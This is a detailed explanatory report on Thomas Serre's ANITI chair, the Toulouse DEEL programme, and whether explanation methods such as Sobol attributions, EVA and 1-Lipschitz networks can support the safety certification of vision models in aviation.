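# Thomas Serre's chair in Toulouse and the certification case for explainable AI

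## What is Serre's chair in Toulouse, and how is it tied to DEEL?

Thomas Serre is a French vision scientist at Brown University who studies how brains see and uses what he learns to build computer vision models. In 2019 he took up an international chair at the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute (ANITI), which is publicly funded. Toulouse is also a base for DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a French-Quebec research programme in which aerospace, rail and car companies look for ways to use machine learning in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people. Thomas Fel, one of Serre's doctoral students, worked at both ANITI and DEEL, and he is an author of much of the group's research on explaining vision models.

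Explainability covers the methods that help people understand the basis for a model's outputs. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) doubts that any single formal definition could fit every use, and instead describes the field by its purposes. He does define attribution methods precisely, as functions that take a model and one input and return a number for every variable in that input. A higher number means that the variable counted for more in the prediction. For a photograph, the numbers form a heatmap over the pixels. Certification means showing that a system meets its safety requirements, using an argument that an authority or assessor accepts.

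### The chair

Serre trained as an engineer in Brittany, received his doctorate from MIT in 2006 and stayed there as a postdoctoral researcher until 2010. His Brown University profile, *Thomas R Serre*, lists his subjects as the computational principles of biological vision, brain-inspired models, and benchmarks that compare human and machine vision. His early funders were American, and the CV that ANITI holds for him lists awards from the National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA.

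The French government invited bids for a few interdisciplinary AI institutes in July 2018 and chose ANITI in Toulouse in April 2019, for a renewable four-year term. ANITI's *General Overview* (2020) lists 24 chairs in three programmes. "Acceptable AI" covered law, ethics, economics and biased data; "certifiable AI" covered robustness, optimisation and the verification of performance guarantees; and "collaborative AI" covered robots, language and human-machine teams. ANITI put Serre's chair, "Reverse-engineering the brain", in the collaborative programme. The certifiable programme included Claire Pagetti's chair on new ways to certify critical AI systems and Joao Marques-Silva's on explaining and verifying deep learning models, so explanation for certification was formally the work of other chairs.

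The chair's own page also supports this. On it, ANITI says that deep networks are still well short of the primate brain in power and versatility, and that the chair aims to use neuroscience to inform a new generation of brain-inspired algorithms. The word "explainability" does not appear. ANITI had a research theme of that name, but the themes on Serre's page are learning from little or complex data, language, neuroscience and robotics. The publications listed are about contour detection, perceptual grouping, object tracking and judging whether two things are the same or different. This list is weak evidence because it stops in 2021, the year Fel started, and the stated aims are better evidence.

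Fel (2021–2024) is one of four doctoral students listed on the page. Aimen Zerroug and Mohit Vaishnav began in 2019, and Mathieu Chalvidal in 2020. Chalvidal split his time equally between Serre's chair and one held by Rufin VanRullen, a Toulouse neuroscientist, according to ANITI's page for VanRullen. The other team members are two postdoctoral researchers, Victor Boutin and Amor Ben-Tanfous.

The chair that Serre held alone ran from 2019 to 2023, according to his CV, and he now appears to be one of four principal investigators on another. The second chair probably explains why Brown University still describes him as holding a chair in late 2026, and why ELLIS's *Thomas Serre*, his entry in a European network of AI researchers, lists ANITI beside Brown as his affiliation. In February 2023 ANITI opened a call for new four-year chairs, which drew 51 proposals. Serre applied with VanRullen,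 the linguist and philosopher Nicholas Asher and the roboticist Olivier Stasse, under the acronym C3-PO. *A center of excellence in Trustworthy AI* (Gratton and Redon, 2024), a presentation by ANITI's two directors, lists 19 chairs after a final selection in April 2024. One is a joint chair on "cobots" (robots that work alongside people) that combines robotics, language, vision and neuroscience, and it is almost certainly the C3-PO project.

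The new chair takes its central idea from global workspace theory in cognitive science, which holds that specialised parts of the mind exchange information through a common space. VanRullen leads the chair, and Serre runs the strand on perception. ANITI lists "novel explainability methods" for computer vision among the expected results, the first time explainability appears in the declared programme of Serre's work in Toulouse. Fel had already been publishing on it for two years. The co-investigators include Alexandre Arnold of Airbus, and the hoped-for applications include safety-critical tasks such as airport traffic management and single-pilot flight.

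ActuIA, a French AI news site, reported that ANITI won a national label as an "AI Cluster" in May 2024 and held the official launch in July 2025. The renewed institute includes 16 laboratories, seven universities and engineering schools and 30 industrial partners, according to News Tank's *IA Cluster de Paris à Nice les premiers projets lauréats détaillés* (2024). Its directors planned on a budget of €90 million, with a target of €30 million from industry. Their presentation lists DEEL as one of the cluster's programmes and describes it as "Certifiable AI for critical embedded systems".

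### DEEL

DEEL is older than ANITI. IRT Saint Exupéry, the Toulouse technological research institute that helps run the programme, dates the idea to September 2017 on its page *DEEL project*. Two Quebec bodies, the aerospace research consortium CRIAQ and the data science institute IVADO, joined in March 2018. Work began in France in September 2018 and in Quebec in May 2019. DEEL joined ANITI once the French government approved the institute, so DEEL and Serre's chair became part of the same institute about seven months after DEEL started.

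Five bodies manage the programme: IRT Saint Exupéry, ANITI, CRIAQ, IVADO and Laval University's Institute Intelligence and Data. IRT Saint Exupéry reports a budget of €30 million and 27 partners, 15 of them industrial. ActuIA names Airbus, Thales, Continental and the French space agency CNES as partners, but puts the budget at only "more than 15 million euros" over five years and may be counting only part of the programme. CS Group, a company in the consortium, lists Thales Canada, CAE, Bombardier and Bell Textron Canada as Canadian partners and puts the Quebec share at $7.5 million.

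The first phase ran from 2018 to 2023 and produced more than 80 publications, eight software libraries (six of them open source) and over 100 deliveries to the industrial partners. A second, four-year phase began in January 2024 and extends the work to text and to mixed data such as images with text. IRT Saint Exupéry says the programme is modelled on how the large technology companies work, with open publication, open-source code and quick transfer into products. Academic researchers and company engineers share premises. The companies inspire the "scientific challenges", and the programme protects the researchers' time to work on them. This matters for judging Fel's papers because an industrial problem can influence what a doctoral student works on without anyone ordering a particular result.

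Certification was part of the case for DEEL from the beginning. According to IRT Saint Exupéry, the founders complained that neural networks had become good enough for critical uses while their theoretical properties remained poorly known, which made it hard to satisfy industrial constraints "such as certification, qualification and explainability of algorithms". That wording lists explainability as a requirement alongside certification, not yet as a means to it. A progress slide in IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL Project* (2021) also lists certifiability and explainable decisions as separate aims. It records 75 people, about 25 planned theses and a white paper on machine learning in certified systems. For the second phase, the institute makes certification the overall goal and puts explainability first among the lines of work that serve it. In Quebec, Université Laval's *L'intelligence artificielle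 au cœur des aéronefs* also presents certification as the key problem DEEL addresses.

### Fel between the institutions

Fel's doctorate shows how the chair and the programme overlap. He defended his thesis in Toulouse on 25 July 2024, with Serre as director and VanRullen among the examiners. CerCo, the Toulouse brain and cognition centre where VanRullen works, lists both Serre and Fel in its NeuroAI team. In his acknowledgments, Fel credits David Vigouroux as the "initial spark" of his time at IRT Saint Exupéry, and thanks the whole DEEL team and the AI team at SNCF, the French national railway, which took him in. He then turns to Brown, where he names Drew Linsley, a researcher in Serre's group, as a second mentor. He also thanks a Gregory, a Laurent and a Claire for watching over his intellectual freedom. These are very probably Grégory Flandin, DEEL's programme director, and Laurent Gardes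 and Claire Nicodème of SNCF, who all co-wrote a paper with him. If so, the industrial partners gave him considerable freedom.

Nine peer-reviewed papers make up the core of the thesis, and Serre is an author of eight. Vigouroux co-wrote four of them, including one with Nicodème on EVA, an attribution method with formal guarantees. The paper without Serre is about 1-Lipschitz networks, which are built so that their output never changes by more than their input does. Louis Béthune of ANITI and Thibaut Boissin of ANITI and IRT Saint Exupéry are among its authors, and DEEL maintains a software library for such networks. The papers show only a slight division between Brown's interests and DEEL's, because the same few people appear on both sides.

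The clearest single case of the overlap is *Xplique* (Fel, Hervier and colleagues, 2022), an open-source toolbox that gathers existing explanation techniques. One module holds more than 14 attribution methods, with metrics for judging them. Another does feature visualisation, which generates an image that activates a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible. The last module tests concepts. A user supplies examples of, say, stripes, and the software finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to stripes. A test then measures how much that direction matters to the model's decisions. Users can combine the modules, for instance to draw a picture of a concept or to locate it in a photograph.

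The paper has fifteen authors. Eight list ANITI as an affiliation, six list IRT Saint Exupéry, five list Brown and three list SNCF, and many list more than one. Fel lists ANITI, Brown and SNCF but not IRT Saint Exupéry, although, according to his thesis, he spent part of his doctorate there. Serre, the last author, lists ANITI and Brown.

Fel and colleagues describe Xplique as part of DEEL and credit its funding to the French national research agency's grant to ANITI. They also thank the US Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation for additional support, Google for computing time, and Brown's computing centre, which Serre directs and which holds a National Institutes of Health grant for its hardware. IRT Saint Exupéry fairly presents Xplique as DEEL's own explainability toolbox, but American science funding also helped pay for it.

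DEEL later continued this line of tools without Serre. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a comparable library for language models, with attribution methods for words and a full procedure for extracting concepts from a model's internal activity. Antonin Poché had worked on Xplique, and most of the other authors come from IRT Saint Exupéry, industry and French universities. Serre and Fel are not authors, but Nicholas Asher, who shares the new chair with Serre, is. Most of the library's options for learning concepts rely on a toolbox Fel wrote after his doctorate. Poché and colleagues point to an industrial trial of the library on notices to pilots. They also advise users to treat explanations as diagnostic evidence and check them against other tests, which would matter to anyone hoping to use a heatmap in a safety case.

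### Motives

Certification appears in the documents as a fairly small part of the motivation for the research. Fel lists six aims of explainability: to build trust in predictions, to bring out what a model has learned, to help with regulation and certification, to uncover biases, to anticipate failures, and to debug models. His example for the certification aim comes from credit scoring rather than aviation. Explanations could help a lender comply with European data protection law. He uses SNCF's autonomous trains as an example twice, but under other aims. In one example, engineers want to know whether the system recognises stop signs and obstacles properly, and in the other, they want to find out why it misread its sensors. The thesis also uses a set of French railway signal images as a running test case.

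In the French summary of his thesis, Fel writes that explainability is a key field for certifying AI systems in critical applications. In the English abstract, he leaves out certification and calls the opacity of the models an obstacle to their "adoption in critical systems". This is only weak evidence that he mentioned certification with his hosts in Toulouse in mind, because people drop phrases when they translate. The toolbox paper is better evidence because it came directly out of DEEL. In it, Fel and colleagues appeal to trust and to the "right to explanation" in European law, and do not mention certification.

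Serre does not appear to have made any public statement about certification. The overview on his Brown profile mentions neither certification nor explainability, but his publications show a lasting interest in explainability. Brown University lists several of his papers on interpretability from 2026, some of them with Julien Colin, another Xplique author. The same list includes a 2022 paper that uses heatmaps from computer vision to help botanists work out which features identify the family of a modern or fossil leaf, a use of explainability that does not involve a safety authority.

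The interest also predates the chair. In *Learning what and where to attend* (2018), Linsley, Shiebler and two colleagues, all at Brown, tried to make a network focus on the parts of an image that people find important. They built an online game, ClickMe, in which a player paints over the most informative parts of a picture while a neural network, shown only the painted parts, has seven seconds to name the object. The game drew 1,235 players and produced 472,946 maps covering 196,499 images.

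To check that the maps marked features people use, Linsley and colleagues flashed partly masked pictures at 120 other people, who had about half a second to decide whether they saw an animal. The participants reached their best performance when 40% of the ClickMe features, or only 6% of the pixels, were visible. A second group saw pictures masked using maps of where people look when they have no task, and did not do as well until the whole image was visible. The researchers then trained a network with an added penalty for attending to different places than the players had. Its accuracy rose, and its features became easier to interpret and closer to those that people use.

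That work already aimed to make the basis of a vision model's decisions understandable, with human perception as the standard, and it predates both ANITI and Fel's arrival. Linsley and Serre later worked with Fel on the part of his thesis that trains networks to imitate human explanations, which uses the ClickMe maps again.

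## Why would certifying a learned system require explanations?

An aircraft maker wins approval for its software mainly by documenting how its engineers built it. The central standard is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Engineers consider what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed, and use this to set an assurance level, from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it would be catastrophic. Higher levels require more evidence. The engineers then break the software's requirements into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code from them. They must be able to trace every requirement to code and all code to a requirement. They also base the tests on the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run. If some code never runs, either a test is missing or the code does something that no requirement calls for.

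### Where a trained network breaks the chain

In visual landing, a camera system finds the runway during an approach so that the aircraft can work out its position. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller's 2025 presentation for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lists this among the concrete uses of machine learning in aviation. DEEL's public dataset for the task is LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection). Most of its images are synthetic views generated from Google Earth, and the rest are labelled frames from videos of real landings.

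Engineers can still write the top-level requirement, for instance that the system must find the runway from a certain distance in certain weather. Nobody can write the detailed requirements beneath it, because that would mean specifying what a runway looks like in pixels at every airport and in every light. The labelled images are used instead.

Training turns images into numerical weights, often millions of them. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out that people cannot interpret these numbers, so engineers cannot trace a requirement to the weights that fulfil it. They add that measuring test coverage becomes pointless. In ordinary code, a test that follows one branch leaves the others untouched, but in a neural network every image exercises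 every neuron to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

Without the trace and the coverage figure, engineers lose their usual way of finding unintended behaviour. Suppose the network had learned to detect the lights in front of the runway and ignore the runway itself. No line of code would show this, and the network would pass every test in which the lights and the runway appear together. The basic reason for wanting explanations in certification is that they might expose such a problem by showing what the network responds to.

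### The DEEL white paper

DEEL's certification workgroup studied the problem before the authorities had issued any detailed guidance. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists 28 contributors. Most come from aerospace and defence: Airbus, its subsidiary Apsys, Safran, Thales, the engineering firm Scalian, the aerospace research laboratory ONERA and the French defence procurement agency DGA. Others come from the railways (SNCF) and the car industry (Renault and Continental), and four belong to IRT Saint Exupéry.

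Neither Serre nor Fel is on the list, but Fel's later co-authors Grégory Flandin and Laurent Gardès are. The group also thanks David Vigouroux and Thibaut Boissin of the DEEL core team. So safety engineers whom Fel would soon work with had already made the case for explainability in certification by the time he began his doctorate. Guillaume Soudain of EASA reviewed the second version, so the agency knew of the argument too.

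The workgroup considers only offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and stops learning before it enters service. It uses "certification" broadly, because the three industries handle it differently. Car equipment has no certification of its own, but a new vehicle model must meet national and international rules, and manufacturers voluntarily follow further safety standards. In rail, the safety case must convince an independent expert. One accepted argument is that a new system adds no risk compared with a similar one already in use. When the group wrote, the European rail software standard recommended AI only for functions at the lowest safety level.

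Delseny and colleagues identify seven main challenges:

- assessing the probability of failure
- resilience, or continuing to operate after a fault
- specifiability, or describing the system fully in requirements
- the quality and representativeness of data
- explainability
- robustness to abnormal or slightly altered inputs
- verifiability, or checking that the system meets its requirements

The chapter on explainability defines understanding a system as being able to infer how it will behave without experimenting on it. To make this possible, an explanation must be interpretable, meaning that people can connect it to what they already know, and complete enough for its purpose. Completeness covers the amount of detail and the conditions under which the explanation holds. Someone predicting the path of a ball, for example, does not need general relativity.

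The level of detail an explanation needs depends on its audience. Users need an explanation that is easy to understand, while developers need a precise account of how inputs lead to outputs. An explanation could give a certification authority confidence by showing how the design works and the reasons for it. Authorities may also want proof that the system's explanations are good enough for its users.

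The workgroup then considers three degrees of autonomy. If a system runs entirely alone, explanations matter mostly after a failure, when investigators try to find the cause and how many other situations it affects. If a system can hand control to a human, the operator needs to know why the handover is happening and what to do next. Delseny and colleagues think that explaining the model's internal logic is unnecessary here and could even do harm by slowing the operator down. If a human supervises every decision, explanations become essential. A doctor reviewing an automated diagnosis needs the reasons for it, while a driver has far less time and mainly needs to see at once which object caused the car's decision.

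They seriously doubt that anyone can supply such explanations. They say the ways of producing explanations that reflect the model's real decision are "not fully reliable or not even feasible". Engineers also lack concrete methods for proving that an explanation is correct. A complete causal account of a network would solve the problem, but anyone who had one could use it instead of the network.

DEEL's certification experts wanted explanations, but their list of open questions includes how far certification needs explainability at all. This is surprising because elsewhere they treat explainability as one of a set of properties that are collectively necessary for using machine learning in their industries. The discrepancy may be because different subgroups wrote the chapters.

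France later ran a larger national programme, Confiance.ai (2021–2024), in which companies including Airbus, Renault, Safran and Thales developed methods and tools for building trustworthy AI into critical products.

### What the authorities ask for

EASA's March 2024 concept paper gives guidance to early applicants. It sets 19 explainability objectives and distinguishes the needs of people who build, assess or investigate a system from the needs of those who operate it.

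Nine objectives concern engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. Applicants should identify who needs an explanation and why, then choose suitable methods. The explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviour. Engineers lose similar assurances when they can no longer trace code to requirements. For image networks, EASA mentions saliency maps (attribution heatmaps) and visualisations of what the network's filters detect. Xplique offers both. EASA calls its examples illustrative and expects them to change as research advances.

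Only three of the nine objectives are about explaining the model in this sense. The other six require a measure of confidence in each output, monitors that check that inputs and outputs stay within set limits, and recorded data that investigators can use later. An applicant could meet most of these six using good instruments, without a theory of what the network has learned.

The remaining ten objectives cover explanations for pilots, air traffic controllers and other users. These explanations should be clear, relevant to the task and given when the user can act on them. The right amount of detail depends on the user's expertise and the urgency of the situation. EASA accepts that a pilot in a time-critical situation may not benefit from an explanation until afterwards. A system that only improves what the pilot sees, such as a display that highlights other aircraft, needs no new kind of explanation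 for its user. A fully autonomous system has no user to receive explanations, but its developers and assessors still need them.

Under one of these objectives, the applicant should ensure "the validity of the specified explanation". EASA suggests ways of meeting most of the objectives on explanations for users, but offers none for this one. The DEEL workgroup found the same gap three years earlier. It matters most for heatmaps, which can look convincing without showing what drove the output.

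EASA's main research project on approving machine learning, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), did not address the gap. EASA gave it three topics: how well models generalise to new data, whether datasets are complete and representative, and how robust models are. Airbus Protect led the work with the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, and Soudain oversaw the robustness task for EASA. The project produced its final report in May 2024. The choice of topics is only weak evidence that EASA considered other problems more urgent than explainability, because EASA designed MLEAP around its objectives for the learning process and handles explainability separately.

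Industry is writing its own standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, through a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. In a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee made the familiar point that humans cannot directly understand a learned model or trace its low-level design to what the aircraft needs. It proposes to address this mostly by controlling the data, the training process and the model's measured performance. The standard's first version will cover only offline supervised learning, up to assurance level C. It leaves out human factors, and so presumably most of what a pilot would need explained.

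EASA has a similar limit and will at first refuse learned components at levels A and B, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. A runway detector whose failure could crash an airliner would almost certainly fall outside both schemes for now.

None of these rules was final by the autumn of 2026. EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. A second proposal will connect them to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It was expected in 2026 (AIN, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025), but EASA (2026) listed neither this proposal nor a final rule in a status paper for a September conference. EASA described explainability in that paper as the information people need to understand a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs, and good documentation could meet that description.

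The agency had also released a new version of its concept paper in June. The draft (EASA, 2026), open to comments until 12 August, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. The joint industry standard has been delayed. Its committee received about 1,800 comments in the first SAE ballot and was aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to the European railway software standard, adds guidance on machine learning and is due to be published in April 2027.

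### Could approval do without explanations?

Many engineers would base the safety argument on evidence other than explanations. They would test the model on independent data, prove some of its properties mathematically, restrict the conditions in which it may operate, and add a monitor that hands over to a simpler system when something looks wrong. Explanations could help during development, but approval would not depend on them.

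The FAA has already agreed to something like this for a minor function. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, which the pilot can accept or reject. The function is level D, so a failure would have little effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a submission with three parts: the network's design and operating conditions, its data and training, and test results showing that it met its requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how such evidence could show compliance. None of the three parts explains how the network reaches its recommendations.

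The argument is stronger for ACAS-Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, because failure there could be far more serious. The original system looks up its advice in very large tables, which small neural networks can approximate using much less memory. Claire Pagetti of ONERA, who held the ANITI chair on certifying critical AI systems and contributed to the DEEL white paper, has worked on this case with engineers from Airbus, Thales and the DGA. In one design from this line of work, the engineers divide the possible encounters into small regions and use formal verification to check the network's advice against the tables. Where the check fails, the drone uses the tables instead. Where it passes, nobody has to know why the network advises a left turn, because the engineers have shown that the advice is acceptable throughout the region. EASA also used ACAS-Xu as a test case in MLEAP, and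 cites a joint report with Collins that found formal methods efficient for meeting some of its objectives.

But ACAS-Xu is an unusually favourable case. Its networks take a handful of numbers, such as distances, angles and speeds, and the tables supply a reference answer. A runway detector takes an image with a huge number of pixels, and no table lists the correct answer for every possible image. Engineers may be able to prove that a slight change in brightness will not move the detected runway, but they cannot prove that the network finds every runway, because nobody can define mathematically which images contain one.

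The other safeguards can miss similar problems. If the network relies on the lights in front of the runway, and the lights appear in all the training and test images, the test results will look excellent. A monitor that watches for unfamiliar inputs may not react either, because a runway with unusual lighting can look ordinary in every other way. Restricting the operating conditions works only if the engineers know which conditions affect the network's output. Explanations are therefore useful for vision systems because they can suggest failures that nobody thought to test for, which the other evidence does badly.

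That is still a smaller role than the word "require" implies. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that when full insight into a model isn't possible, EASA expects additional safety measures to cover the remaining risk, so a lack of explanation need not rule out approval. Explanations are also better at raising doubts than at settling them. If a heatmap suggests that the network relies on the lights, engineers can test this by removing the lights from some images, so the heatmap method need not always be right. If the heatmap suggests that the network relies on the runway, an assessor has learned little unless there is independent reason to trust the method.

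## Can an explanation come with a guarantee?

A heatmap would be stronger evidence in a safety case if it came with a mathematical guarantee. Researchers connected with DEEL and ANITI have produced explanations with such guarantees, but the guarantees cover only small changes to one image at a time, and they weaken or disappear on large networks. Fel began with a method that has no guarantee, and his later work aimed to remove its main weakness.

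### The Sobol method

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) adapts Sobol indices, which engineers already use to study physical systems. These indices divide the variance of a system's output among its inputs. To apply them to a photograph, the researchers lay an 11-by-11 grid over it and darken each cell by a random amount. They run the network on many such versions and record how much its score for the predicted class varies.

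The total Sobol index of a cell is the share of this variance that involves the cell, either alone or in combination with others:

total index of a cell = (average variance left when every other cell is fixed) ÷ (total variance)

The combinations matter because covering one eye in a picture of a face may barely change the score, while covering both changes it a lot. With one eye covered, the network can still use the other. A method that covers one cell at a time would rate both eyes as unimportant, but the total index includes their joint effect.

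The method needs only the network's outputs, so it also works on a model whose supplier keeps the internals secret. It runs the network 3,936 times per image, compared with 8,000 for RISE, the leading method of this type at the time. RISE also covers random parts of the image, but only switches them on or off.

Fel and colleagues compared the heatmaps using a test called deletion. The test replaces pixels with grey, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and measures how quickly the network's score falls. A lower result is better. On the standard network ResNet50V2, the Sobol method got 0.121, RISE 0.127 and a random ordering 0.235. Sobol also beat RISE on three other networks, but never by more than 0.015, so its main advantage is that it needs less computation. Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the network's internals, did slightly better than Sobol on those three.

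Sampling works well here because variance is an average, which a few thousand samples can estimate, but those samples can't rule out exceptions. An image divided into 64 segments, each either visible or hidden, has 2^64 versions, which is more than 10^19. If the segments can also be partly darkened, the number is infinite. A rare combination that flips the network's decision adds almost nothing to the variance, and the samples will probably miss it. Delseny and colleagues similarly point out that failing to find an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that changes a model's answer, does not prove that none exists.

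### EVA

In *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022), Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues replaced the samples with calculated bounds. Mélanie Ducoffe works for Airbus, and the other authors include Serre, Vigouroux, Nicodème and an engineer from Thales Alenia Space. They write that their method, EVA, "opens the doors of certification", which they consider necessary for safety-critical applications.

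EVA starts from a perturbation ball, the set of all images that differ from the original by no more than a chosen radius. In the experiments, the radius limits how far each pixel value may move. Verified perturbation analysis then calculates a lower and an upper bound for each of the network's outputs, and these bounds hold for every image in the ball. The simplest version passes ranges through the network layer by layer. If a neuron adds two inputs that each lie between 0 and 1, its value must lie between 0 and 2.

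Such bounds are safe but often too wide. Suppose a later layer subtracts a value from itself. The answer is always 0, but simple range arithmetic treats the two copies as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. Tighter methods track how each neuron depends on the original pixels, which takes more computation.

The next quantity is the adversarial overlap, the largest lead that any other class can gain over the predicted class anywhere in the ball. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a realistic network, but the bounds provide an upper limit:

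overlap bound = (highest upper bound among the other classes) − (lower bound of the predicted class)

If the result is zero or less, no image in the ball can change the decision. To score a region, EVA calculates the overlap bound twice, once with all pixels free to vary and once with the region's pixels held fixed:

EVA score of a region = (overlap bound with everything free) − (overlap bound with the region fixed)

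In an invented example, a network labels a picture "runway", with "road" as the closest alternative. When every pixel may vary, the runway score could fall to 3 and the road score could rise to 5, so the overlap bound is 2 and a change of label can't be ruled out. With the runway markings held fixed, the runway score stays above 4.5 and the road score below 4. The bound is now −0.5, so the markings receive a score of 2 − (−0.5) = 2.5. Repeating this for each cell of a 12-by-12 grid gives a heatmap.

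Fel and colleagues compared EVA with up to ten other methods on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) and full-size photographs (ImageNet). Besides deletion, they used insertion, which starts from random noise and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. They also used μFidelity, which measures how well the importance of a group of pixels predicts the fall in the score when those pixels are replaced. The table gives EVA's result, then the best result among the other methods.

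| Images | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | μFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.089 / 0.185 | 0.736 / 0.633 | 0.428 / 0.378 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.164 / 0.171 | 0.290 / 0.326 | 0.352 / 0.157 |
| ImageNet | 0.070 / 0.051 | 0.289 / 0.285 | 0.048 / 0.154 |

EVA is clearly ahead on the digits and mostly ahead on CIFAR-10, but its results on ImageNet are mixed. Another test measures how easily an attacker can change the decision by altering only the highest-ranked pixels. On that test, EVA came second to Greedy-AS on all three datasets. Greedy-AS searches for attacks directly and is far slower, taking 4,618 seconds for a batch of CIFAR-10 explanations that took EVA about 13.

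Tighter bounds generally improved the explanations. On MNIST, the simplest range method gave an average overlap bound of 4.58 and a μFidelity of 0.222, while the tightest combination of methods gave 1.55 and 0.428. One method was an exception, with a tighter average bound (2.66) than the simplest method but slightly worse explanations. The researchers expect EVA to improve as verification does, which is reasonable, though they tested only four settings on one small network.

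They also built a version of EVA that estimates the overlap by sampling, without a guarantee. It did worse on MNIST by most measures, but on CIFAR-10 it had a higher μFidelity than the verified version, 0.397 against 0.352. The verified version was more than ten times faster on both datasets. The case for the bounds therefore depends mostly on speed and the guarantee they provide, because the test results were mixed.

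### What EVA proves

In the runway example, the bound of −0.5 proves that no change within the radius can alter the label as long as the markings stay the same. But the heatmap shows only the score of 2.5, and a fall in the bound from 6 to 3.5 would give the same score. In that case, the label might still change with the markings fixed, so an assessor would need to see the bounds as well as the heatmap.

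The score also has no guarantee of its own. It is the difference between two upper bounds, which can be larger or smaller than the true difference. The true overlaps behind the bounds of 2 and −0.5 might both be −1, in which case the markings would make no difference to the worst case but still score 2.5. If the true overlaps were 2 and −3, the right score would be 5. Part of a region's score may just reflect how loose the calculation becomes when more pixels vary. Fel and colleagues prove that EVA ranks first the pixels needed for the closest adversarial example, but the proof uses the exact overlap, which they cannot calculate, and assumes that there is only one closest example.

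The radius also limits the guarantee. An engineer who suspects that a runway detector relies on the approach lights wants to know what happens when the lights are missing. Removing them changes a few pixels by a large amount. A proof about small changes to every pixel doesn't cover this case unless the radius is big enough to include an image without lights, and the bounds would then probably be too loose to prove anything. Each proof also concerns a single image, so engineers could analyze thousands of test images without proving anything about the next landing.

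On ImageNet, EVA loses its guarantee. The network was too large for tight verification, so the researchers sampled altered images and recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron in the second-to-last layer. They then applied verified bounds only to the rest of the calculation. Samples never reach all the extremes, so some images in the ball can fall outside the recorded ranges. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this version "sacrifices theoretical guarantees". EVA also took over an hour and a half to explain 100 images. This is a serious limit for certification because a practical runway detector would resemble the ImageNet network more than the digit reader.

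### Networks that are robust by construction

Another way to get a guarantee is to change the network. The DEEL white paper had called for models with built-in robustness and named Lipschitz networks as a candidate. In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) studied how such networks affect explanations. Fel is a co-author, and Franck Mamalet, of IRT Saint Exupéry, had also contributed to the white paper.

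A function f is 1-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs x and z,

‖f(x) − f(z)‖ ≤ ‖x − z‖

In a 1-Lipschitz network, the output never changes by more than the input does. Engineers can ensure this by constraining every layer, because a chain of 1-Lipschitz steps is also 1-Lipschitz. Suppose a positive output means "cat" and a negative one means "dog", and the network gives 0.8 for a picture of a cat. The output must fall by 0.8 to reach zero, so any change to the picture that turns the answer into "dog" must have a total size of at least 0.8. This guarantee requires no extra computation and applies to every image, although its size varies from one image to the next.

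The benefit for explanations comes from the gradient, which shows how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. In ordinary networks, gradient maps are noisy, and following the gradient usually adds faint noise that flips the answer without visibly changing the picture. Serrurier and colleagues train their networks with a loss from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. Here the distributions are the images of two classes. They prove that for the ideal solution, the gradient points towards the nearest adversarial example and along the path from the image to the other class. In their experiments, following the gradient visibly turns a handwritten 0 into a 5. The gradient map therefore shows what would have to change in the image for the network to give another answer.

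The measurements support this. On all four datasets, the plain gradient map of the 1-Lipschitz network had a higher μFidelity than any of the five explanation methods achieved on an ordinary network. On ImageNet it reached 0.240, compared with 0.004 for the ordinary network's gradient map. The 1-Lipschitz network's maps also matched the human ClickMe maps better than those of over 100 other networks, including one that Serre's group had trained to imitate people.

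But the proof about the gradient concerns an ideal network that training only approximates. The robustness guarantee holds for the trained network, while the quality of its explanations is an experimental finding. The researchers found the pictures produced by following the gradient less convincing on ImageNet, perhaps because its 1,000 classes make the transport problem harder. The 1-Lipschitz network was also less accurate. It classified 67% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 75% for the ordinary network, and doubling its parameters raised that only to 70%. Training took three to six times as long. In a safety case, a company would face a difficult choice between an explainable and robust detector and one that makes fewer mistakes on normal images.

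### Provably sufficient explanations

João Marques-Silva, another of ANITI's chair holders, sets a stricter standard. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), he objects that two inputs may share all the features that one of the usual explanations highlights and still get different predictions. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), which he co-wrote, concludes that explanations from methods that treat the model as a black box "ought not be used in high-risk settings". That would exclude RISE and the Sobol method. EVA does use the network's internals, but its scores don't meet his standard either.

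His alternative is the abductive explanation, a minimal set of input features that guarantees the prediction. If those features keep their values, the prediction stays the same whatever values the others take, and dropping any feature from the set breaks this guarantee. For a photograph, the explanation would be a set of pixels with a proof that changing the others cannot change the prediction.

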